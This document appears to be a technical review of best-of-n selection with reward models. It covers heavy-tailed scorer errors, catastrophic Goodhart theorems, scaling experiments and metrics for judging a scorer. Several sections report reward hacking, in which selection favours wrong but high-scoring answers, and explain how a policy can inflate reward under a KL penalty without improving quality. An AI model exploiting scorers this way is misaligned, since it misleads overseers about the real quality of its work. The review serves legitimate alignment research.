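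The variance may also be a poor guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, most score distributions had longer tails on the low side. Wrong answers may therefore have had a larger variance partly because some scored extremely low, which is harmless in best-of-n. The normal distribution also often fit poorly. For the smallest Skywork model, it passed a goodness-of-fit test for wrong answers' scores in only 23% of cases.

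On the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, however, accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 16% at n = 32 to 5% at n = 8,192. Because they grouped problems by whether hacking occurred, this result shows how severe hacking can be rather than how common it is. Accuracy changed little up to n = 512, so a test with a few hundred samples could easily have missed the decline.

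They also used the crossover to decide when to stop sampling early. As scores come in, a program fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. The program stops sampling if the other distribution has the larger spread and the pool has reached the estimated crossover. It always draws at least 32 answers.

With a planned pool of 8,192, the rule cut computation by 28% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the hacking problems, accuracy rose from 5% to 9%, still below the 16% at n = 32, so the rule often stops too late. It can also fail when wrong answers have the higher mean, as they did in 11% of cases, because it then treats them as correct. It would stop early enough to do harm only if correct answers also had the larger spread, which was true in 1.4% of cases.

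### Is heavy-tailed failure regressional or extremal?

Work on heavy-tailed errors in this field goes back to a 2023 blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, and a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The posts treat the problem as regressional Goodhart because the error is independent of quality and selection favors candidates with too much of it. One of the writers explained in the comments that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but that they wanted to show that selection can fail even when error and quality are independent.

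This failure can be labeled by its cause, which is noise, or by its effect on the quality curve, which is the downturn typical of extremal Goodhart. For someone choosing a pool size, the downturn matters more than the label. It also matters whether the error depends on quality, because if the two are independent, the eventual result is no worse than with no selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso developed the posts into a paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). It mainly studies reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, which is supposed to keep a model close to its original behavior and so limit the damage from a flawed reward. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, just by producing extremely high-reward answers slightly more often. If the heavy tail comes from error,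 the model can do this without being any better than it was at the start. With light-tailed rewards, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward.

Two more of their theorems are closer to best-of-n. They concern what happens when someone keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold without limit, as in rejection sampling with an ever stricter standard. Both assume that error and quality are independent:

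- If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the average of all answers.
- If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted answers grows without limit.

The posts give an intuition for the difference. When two independent normal quantities have a large sum, usually both are fairly large, because one very extreme value is much less likely than two moderate ones. With two heavy-tailed quantities, usually one is huge and the other is ordinary, and if the error has the heavier tail, the huge one is nearly always the error.

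Kwa and colleagues then checked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat but ambiguous on random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The small model's scores on 30,000 random strings were approximately normal.

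They also searched for inputs that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the language model was so unlikely to produce it that it posed no practical risk. The evidence suggested light tails, but only for two models that are now old. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove that the error is light-tailed.

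Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality could not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurred because error and quality are not independent. Answers with very high error may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

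They also give an example showing that the good result for light tails is fragile. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average, and no errors for the rest. This scorer is strictly better than one that makes the same errors for every answer. Yet as the threshold rises, the accepted answers return to average quality, whereas with equal errors for all answers their quality would grow without limit. The highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers no longer get errors that raise their scores.

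One reviewer of the original post called the independence assumption implausible for similar reasons. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its merit, but it may not be if the proposal is extremely effective at manipulating its reader. The expert's error would then hardly behave like independent noise.

### Limits on the score do not limit the damage

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a more reassuring result for best-of-n. They consider scores for which the probability of exceeding t in either direction is at most

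$$2\exp\left(-(t/K)^\theta\right),$$

where K sets the scale. The exponent θ is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution, 1 for exponential tails, and below 1 for heavy tails. They show that the average score of the best-of-n winner grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

Going from n = 16 to n = 256 doubles log n, which raises the limit on the score by a factor of about 1.4 with normal-like tails and by a factor of 4 with heavy tails (θ = 0.5). Even with heavy tails, the score cannot explode as it can in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it cannot raise the frequency of an extremely rare answer as much as training can. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for scores of this kind.

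However, their result limits the score, not the true quality. In the 1% example, best-of-256 would be right only 17% of the time even if all scores were between 0 and 1, so that none was extreme. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounding the reward to prevent catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects training. This would not help in best-of-n, because compressing the scores into a fixed range leaves their order unchanged.

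## What experiments show as the pool grows

In theory, a larger pool can keep improving the selected answer, stop improving it, or make it worse. Experiments with pools of 3 to 60,000 candidates have found all three outcomes. With reward models from the last few years, clear declines are uncommon up to a few hundred candidates, but a few scorers make the selected answer worse with pools as small as two.

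### An early decline on GSM8K

In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues reported that accuracy rose until n = 400 and then began to fall. Their generator and verifier were both GPT-3 models with 6 billion parameters, and a solution counted as correct if its final number matched the answer key. They showed the fall in a graph and suggested that a long enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

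The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each training problem, so a search over thousands could turn up kinds of mistakes the verifier had rarely seen. With 3,200 samples, accuracy was highest when the final answer came from a vote among roughly the 30 top-scored solutions, so the candidates just below first place were still useful. Cobbe and colleagues used n = 100 for most of their tests, which captured most of the benefit with modest computation.

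### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring such a decline precisely takes a very large number of quality judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers that GPT-3 models had written to a wide range of instructions. The researchers trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with a small scorer on answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model and used the gold model to score the winning answers.

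The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the unaided model. The average gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

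KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow. If a scorer's results peak at n = 64, the formula gives 85% of the maximum gain at n = 8 and 92% at n = 512. The gain doesn't disappear entirely until about 900,000 samples. In this setting, a pool several times too large wastes computation but reduces quality only slightly.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted its results well. They also varied the parts of the system:

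- **Scorer size.** Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their results bent down less. Both constants changed smoothly with size, which made it possible to predict the peak gold score for a scorer of a given size.
- **Training data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. Training four times on the same data did not help, while four times as much new data helped substantially.
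- **Generator size.** A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same n for both, so a better generator did not make the scorer noticeably easier or harder to fool. The comparison covered only two sizes.

The design's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models may have much in common, so the results might not carry over to human judges. If a small scorer and the gold model both overrate the same kind of answer, those answers count as good in the experiment.

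### What the 2026 re-examination adds

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer and larger models to look for one. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and their scorers were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each scorer on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

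They started from a simple model in which the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the gain from selection can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The bound combines two limits:

1. A procedure that departs from the original model by a divergence of K can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its scorer is.
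2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the scorer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

The second limit implies that the peak gain should grow very slowly, with the square root of log M. In the experiment with the smallest scorer, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A curve proportional to the square root of M explained 80%, and a straight line 57%. On the fitted curve, each eightfold increase in data adds slightly less to the peak gain than the one before. The pattern also held for the larger scorers and when random noise had changed about a third of the preference labels.

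The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the fit suggests. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest scorer, so the data barely distinguish it from the square root of log M. The square root did fit better for the larger scorers when the labels had no noise. Under either formula, gathering more comparisons improves the best achievable result only slowly.

In the re-examination, the best pool size also depends on the amount of training data. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1. In the theoretical model, the largest useful pool therefore grows with M, at a rate between the square root of M and M. A pool size that suits a scorer trained on 300,000 comparisons may be far too large for one trained on 600. The fits describe the height of the peak but not how far quality falls after it, and the gold standard is still a model.

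### Math problems with 256 answers each

Gold models give every answer a graded score, but for math problems an answer key can provide the true quality instead. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Four open reward models scored these answers: three from the Skywork V2 family, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and Tulu 3, with 8 billion.

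When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves clearly fell up to n = 256. Several peaked early, two of them at n = 12. The curves were mostly flat after the peak, and the largest drop from peak to end was 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only the curve for the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH500 was still at its highest point at n = 256. Small declines remain possible, since the uncertainty range for one scorer extended to a fall of 2.8 points.

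The researchers then gave the reward models only the answer, without the question. With Tulu 3 on MATH500, the best pool size fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was 6.0 points below the peak, a drop much larger than chance would explain.

The missing question seems to be the obvious cause, but two further tests point elsewhere. In one, the words "[Question omitted]" replaced the question. In the other, each answer came with a question from a different problem. The results for Tulu 3 were:

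| Input to the reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1% of answers, relative to all answers | Best n | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (unclear) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Question masked | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (unclear) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (unclear) |

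Masking the question did little harm. But the answer-only test also put the answer where the user's message normally goes in the chat, so the reward model received its input in an unfamiliar form. Gui and colleagues conclude that they cannot attribute the fall to the missing question alone and that the changed format may matter.

In the answer-only test, Tulu 3's top-scored answers were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations and were less likely to include a clearly marked final answer. With normal input, its top-scored answers were more likely to include one. The scorer had apparently begun to favor incomplete solutions, though these features do not show what caused the high scores.

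Lower pairwise accuracy did not always make best-of-n accuracy fall as n grew. On GSM8K, Tulu 3's pairwise accuracy when given only the answers was 57%, slightly lower than on MATH500, yet its best-of-n accuracy at n = 256 was only 0.2 points below its peak. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model kept a pairwise accuracy of 80% on MATH500 without the question, and its best-of-n results were still highest at n = 256.

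### Thirteen reward models on five public tasks

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset for evaluating reward models. It has 32 answers to each prompt, and its answers come from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks are competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following explicit instructions (IFEval). Each task has an automatic check for correctness. Testing 13 reward models on each task gave 65 combinations.

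In 59 of the 65, the four top-scored answers to a prompt were on average more often correct than the full set of 32. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Fall by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
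| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The answer-only result for Tulu 3 is the only other clear case among the 81 combinations of task, scorer and input in the two main studies. Four of the six scorers in the table did best at n = 1, so any selection made the programs worse. These four also ranked fewer than half of all pairs correctly, so their errors were not confined to the highest scores.

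Nemotron, by far the largest of the six scorers, also failed, so size alone did not prevent failure. Starling 7B-alpha was among the worst on MBPP+, even though Kwa and colleagues had found its scores to be roughly normal on ordinary answers, so a roughly normal score distribution did not prevent failure either.

The wrong programs that these scorers ranked highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it did. A reward model scores a program without running it, so it may favor programs that look polished, though this comparison does not prove that explanation.

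The generator also mattered. When Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, the four that Eurus ranked highest were correct 13 points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 13 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 18 points from its peak. The other five scorers also did well with some generators and badly with others. A team that changes its generator therefore can't assume its old pool size is still safe.

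Gui and colleagues included a deliberately naive scorer based on verbosity to check that their method could detect failures outside code. Its top-ranked answers were worse than average on all five tasks. The absence of failures among the learned scorers on the four non-code tasks therefore reflects the scorers rather than an inability of the method to detect failures there. This result depends slightly on how many answers count as the top. With the top two instead of the top four, one scorer's top answers on GPQA were also worse than average.

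### Programs and the tests that check them

Running a program against tests gives more direct evidence than reading it. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how much this helps on four programming benchmarks. One generator was a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In one setup, the model chose among 50 programs using the benchmark's visible tests. In the other, it wrote its own tests, and the selection rule looked for groups of programs that passed the same ones. Separate hidden tests determined whether the chosen program was correct.

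| Benchmark | One attempt | n = 50, model's own tests | n = 50, benchmark's visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Selection helped in every case, including on MBPP+, where six reward models had failed. Most of the gain came at small n. With visible tests on MBPP+, the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model had 83% of its eventual gain by n = 4 and 93% by n = 8. Larger pools can still help substantially on difficult tasks. On BigCodeBench, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model rose from 26.7% with one attempt to 67.0% with 50, close to the 70.8% that perfect selection would have achieved. The visible tests there came from the same suite as the hidden ones, so they were probably better than most users' tests.

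The model's own tests were weaker, mainly because many right and wrong programs gave identical results on them. Galanti and colleagues increased the pool to 500 programs and calculated the best any selector could do using only the test results. Across the benchmarks, that limit was 5.4 to 18.6 points below perfect selection. The actual selection rule lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points because it did not fully use the test results. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500, so no scorer could have selected one.

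Small test sets let through many wrong programs. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) measured this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When checked with a single test, 86% of the wrong programs passed, and with ten tests, 60% did. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 51%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises the same problem for systems that keep sampling until a solution passes, since the first one to pass may be wrong.

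Wrong programs that pass every test tie with the correct ones, so with weak tests of this kind, accuracy levels off rather than falls as the pool grows. If 30% of a model's programs are correct and pass all ten tests, and 60% of the wrong ones also pass all ten, accuracy levels off at 42%.

When a system ranks programs by how many tests they pass, accuracy can fall as the pool grows if some tests are wrong, because a wrong program may pass more tests than any correct one. *ACES* (2026) reports that on MBPP, the accuracy of counting every test equally fell from 70.8% with 20 programs to 68.6% with 200. On the paper's other benchmarks, results stayed about the same. A method that learned how much weight to give each test reached its highest accuracy with all 200 programs on every benchmark, so the larger pool could still improve results.

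### Software agents and robots

Experiments with agents usually use much smaller pools, because one attempt at a software task can take many steps, but most still show gains. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), which compared pools of up to 26 attempts, success on SWE-bench Verified rose substantially with the number of attempts, both for a scorer that ran tests and for one that only read the agent's work. At n = 26, the scorer that only read the work reached a success rate of 42.8% when it saw the agent's full record and 37.6% when it saw only the final code change. However, the agent's reasoning could also mislead this scorer.

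*SWE-Master* (2026) used a scorer that predicts the outcome of software tests without running them. Success on the same benchmark rose steadily with more attempts and stayed close to what perfect selection would have achieved.

A system can achieve a good final score even when its selection is weak. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a Gemini model chose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of tasks, more than any of the three generators solved alone. Random selection would have solved 76.1% and perfect selection 84.4%, so the scorer achieved only about 25% of the possible gain over random selection. A pool of three is also unlikely to include one of the rare attempts that the scorer overrates.

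Two papers report problems with larger pools. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the developers of the coding agent TRAE stopped using majority voting because performance declined as they sampled more solutions. Voting picks the most common solution rather than the highest-scored one, so this is only indirect evidence about best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favored candidates whose predicted scores for safety and task success were too optimistic.

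### Why the results differ

The scorer seems to matter more than the type of task. On MBPP+, the chosen programs got worse from the second candidate on when some reward models picked them, but kept improving up to n = 50 when visible tests did. On MATH500, with the same reward model and the same answers, results either stayed flat or clearly fell as the pool grew, depending on how the researchers presented the input.

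Gao and colleagues found that quality fell with every scorer, while the curves for mathematics are mostly flat. Many of their scorers were tiny by today's standards, their pools were up to 200 times larger, and they measured quality by a graded score on open-ended instructions. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the contrast.

The pool size at which accuracy stops improving varies widely between experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or declines beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates. Yet accuracy peaked at n = 2 for Eurus on MBPP+, and it kept improving until n = 400 with the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. Yano and colleagues found that average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, although accuracy was falling on the problems they classed as reward hacking.

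The flat and rising curves also cover only the pool sizes tested. Gui and colleagues collected 256 answers per math problem, so they would have missed a decline like the one on GSM8K in 2021, which began after 400. If a scorer is badly wrong only about the top thousandth of a model's answers, the error would barely affect results at n = 32, and pools in agent experiments are usually even smaller. The steady gains in those experiments are therefore weak evidence about what happens in a pool of thousands.

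## Measuring whether a scorer is good enough at the top

Best-of-n results change with the scorer, the generator and even the input format, so a team planning to use the method should test its own combination. The test needs a set of prompts, several answers to each, the scorer's scores, and a trusted measure of quality such as an answer key or careful human ratings. The same data can make a scorer look good or poor, depending on which summary statistic the team calculates.

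### Six summaries of the same scores

| Measure | What it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all prompts | How closely scores follow true quality over every answer to every prompt | Whether the scorer can tell apart answers to the same prompt |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of same-prompt pairs with the better answer first | Whether the errors are at the top or lower down |
| Within-prompt correlation | How closely scores follow true quality among answers to the same prompt | Whether the errors are at the top or lower down |
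| Top-1 accuracy | Share of pools in which the scorer's first choice is the best candidate | How much worse its other choices are |
| Recovery | Share of the gain of perfect selection over random selection | How large that gain is, and what happens at other pool sizes |
| Quality curve | Average true quality of the selected answer at every n | Anything beyond the largest pool tested |

Landesberg notes that practitioners often check a judge with a single overall figure, such as its correlation with reference scores across all prompts. That figure can be high even if the judge always picks the wrong answer. Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one:

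| Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 0.9 | 80 |
| Easy question, answer B | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard question, answer A | 0.3 | 20 |
| Hard question, answer B | 0.2 | 30 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, because the judge correctly gives much higher scores to the easy question's answers. But for each question, it scores the worse answer higher. The within-prompt correlation reveals this error because it is calculated after subtracting each prompt's average score and average quality from the figures for its answers. In this example, it is −1.

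Recovery measures the selection itself:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{scorer}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{perfect}} - V_{\text{random}}},$$

where each V is the true quality of the selected answers, averaged over prompts. In the example, random selection gives 0.55, perfect selection 0.60 and the judge 0.50, so recovery is −100%. A team should report recovery together with the size of the possible gain, since even 90% recovery is worth little when the candidates are nearly equal.

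### A moderate correlation and a small gain

In March 2026, Landesberg compared these measures on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidates: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used reference scores that came with the data as the measure of true quality, but did not recheck them and acknowledges that they are only approximate.

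| Measure | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all prompts | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairwise accuracy where the two scores differ | 67.6% |
| Pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half right | 55.2% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random pick would find the best of four candidates 25% of the time, and GPT-5 closed only about 9% of the gap between that and perfect top-1 accuracy. It closed 21% of the gap in quality, so it was apparently somewhat better at avoiding weak candidates than at finding the best one.

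The overall correlation was higher mainly because prompts differed from each other much more than the candidates for any one prompt did. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Only the remaining 19% and 26% came from differences between candidates. The overall correlation combines the two levels:

$$r = \sqrt{B_S B_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{W_S W_O}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

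B and W are the shares of variance between and within prompts, S refers to the judge's scores, and O refers to the reference scores. The within-prompt part is $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get better answers, which best-of-n does not use. The overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if GPT-5's scores had been useless for choosing between candidates, and only about 0.63 if they had matched the candidates' relative quality perfectly with the same spread.

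A developer can improve the overall correlation without improving selection. Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with a curve that never reverses the order of any two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The same five judges also scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all prompts | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
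|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery was within about six points of the within-prompt correlation. The model with normal noise makes the two equal at every pool size, so it seems a fair approximation here for pools of four. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 starts to give a worthwhile gain at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4.

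Within-prompt correlation still can't replace recovery. Like pairwise accuracy, it covers the whole range of scores, so it can mislead in the same way for large pools. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher within-prompt correlation than Claude Sonnet 4 but a lower recovery, although with 500 prompts that difference could be chance.

### Tied scores and direct comparisons

Many of GPT-5's errors were ties. Its scores took so few different values that 66.5% of pairs of candidates for the same prompt tied, while only 16% tied on their reference scores. GPT-5's pairwise accuracy is 67.6% if ties are left out and 55.2% if they count as half right. The lower figure is closer to what users experience, because best-of-n has to break ties at random.

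To find out whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart, Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs and asked which answer was better:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery in pools of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it chose one of them 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It could evidently detect differences that were missing from its separate scores. These figures somewhat overstate its ability because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

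This gain did not carry over reliably to larger pools. Four candidates make six pairs, so comparing them all takes six calls to the judge instead of four, and each call has to include two answers. Landesberg tested this on a small scale, and also tried using only four of the six comparisons to save computation:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | With all six comparisons | With four comparisons |
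|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens and recovered less of the possible gain. If recovery varies between prompts as much as it did in the main test, the margin of error is roughly 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40, so chance could explain the differences between methods. Chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 recovered 80% here and 21% in the main test, so other conditions probably differed too.

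In an earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons had instead done better, with 51% recovery against 21% for separate scores, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. The evidence supports testing direct comparisons at the intended pool size and cost, but not assuming that they will help.

### Easy candidates improve every figure

The Chatbot Arena data also included a fifth answer to each prompt, which Llama-3.3-70B had written under instructions to be unhelpful. Adding it to the test changed the results for GPT-5 dramatically:

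| Measure | Four similar candidates | With the unhelpful answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all prompts | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Pairwise accuracy where the scores differ | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge was no better than before at choosing between the four similar answers. It correctly ordered 98% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, and these easy decisions raised the averages. Recovery also rose, because random selection now sometimes returned the unhelpful answer and GPT-5 almost never did. Recovery is the right kind of measure for best-of-n, but it also describes only the pools tested.

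The test pools should therefore come from the generator and prompts that the team will use. In one such pilot, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four Llama-3.3-70B answers to each prompt, with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

Larger experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* show that answers from other models can even point to the wrong scorer. They used Pythia-2.8B as the generator and a strong reward model as the standard of true quality. One scorer had learned only from other models' answers, and another only from Pythia's own:

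| Scorer's training data | Pairwise accuracy on other models' answers | Pairwise accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | 76% | 59% |
| Pythia's answers | 63% | 66% |

A public test set made of other models' answers would favor the scorer that is worse at ranking this generator's candidates.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

Recovery at n = 4 does not show what recovery will be at n = 64. Testing every pool size separately would take many samples, but a team can estimate the whole curve from one large pool per prompt. The team draws K answers, scores them, and finds the true quality of each. Then, for each n up to K, it calculates the average true quality of the top-scored answer across all subsets of n answers.

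It can do this exactly, without simulation. Number the answers from 1 for the lowest score to K for the highest, and let $q_{(j)}$ be the true quality of answer j. Answer j wins a subset if the subset includes it and the other n − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 answers below it. There are $\binom{j-1}{n-1}$ such subsets, out of $\binom{K}{n}$ in total. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{j=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\; q_{(j)},$$

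which the team then averages over prompts. Tied answers again take the average quality of their group. Gui and colleagues use this estimator and point out that it is unbiased for every n up to K.

Earlier, two scorers ranked the same ten answers to a math problem, five correct and five wrong, and both had an AUROC of 0.72. The formula gives these estimates for them:

| n | Scorer with two correct answers on top | Scorer with a wrong answer on top |
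|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 78% | 55% |
| 8 | 98% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

For example, when n = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and the scorer with correct answers on top gives a correct answer the higher score in 28 of them.

When a best-of-n curve is estimated from K answers to a single prompt, its values near n = K mean very little. The top-scored answer has a weight of n/K in the estimate, so at n = K the result depends on one answer per prompt. With 500 prompts and right-or-wrong answers, the standard error at that point can be as large as 2.2 percentage points. A team that cares about n = 64 will get a steadier estimate from 256 answers per prompt than from 64. The curve can't be safely extended past K, however large K is.

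The highest point of an estimated curve also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the winner's score is. Some pool size will look best partly by luck, and the curve will seem to fall after it. To decide whether a decline is real, Gui and colleagues resample the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's answers together, and calculate a margin of error wide enough to cover every pool size they might have picked as the peak. They count a decline only if the drop from the peak to the largest pool exceeds that margin.

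Finding the true quality of so many answers takes the most effort. An answer key or a set of tests greatly reduces that effort, but human ratings do not. Landesberg found that a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts was enough for a rough estimate of recovery at n = 4. The estimate was 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%, compared with 21% for the full set. An estimate this rough would be enough to reject this judge, but not to choose between two similar ones.

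### What public benchmarks predict

Many teams choose a reward model from a public ranking before they run any tests of their own. Older benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to best-of-n because it gives the scorer four answers to each prompt, only one of them correct. The scorer succeeds only if it ranks the correct answer first, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are real user questions that other benchmarks had not used.

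Testing whether a correct answer beats three wrong ones puts more weight on the top of the ranking than comparing pairs does. The leftmost tenth of the ROC curve gets 27% of the weight, compared with 10% for a single pair. That is still far less than in a pool of 64, where a correct answer may have to beat dozens of wrong ones. Since real pools often contain several correct answers, the benchmark also includes 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which the scorer should rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

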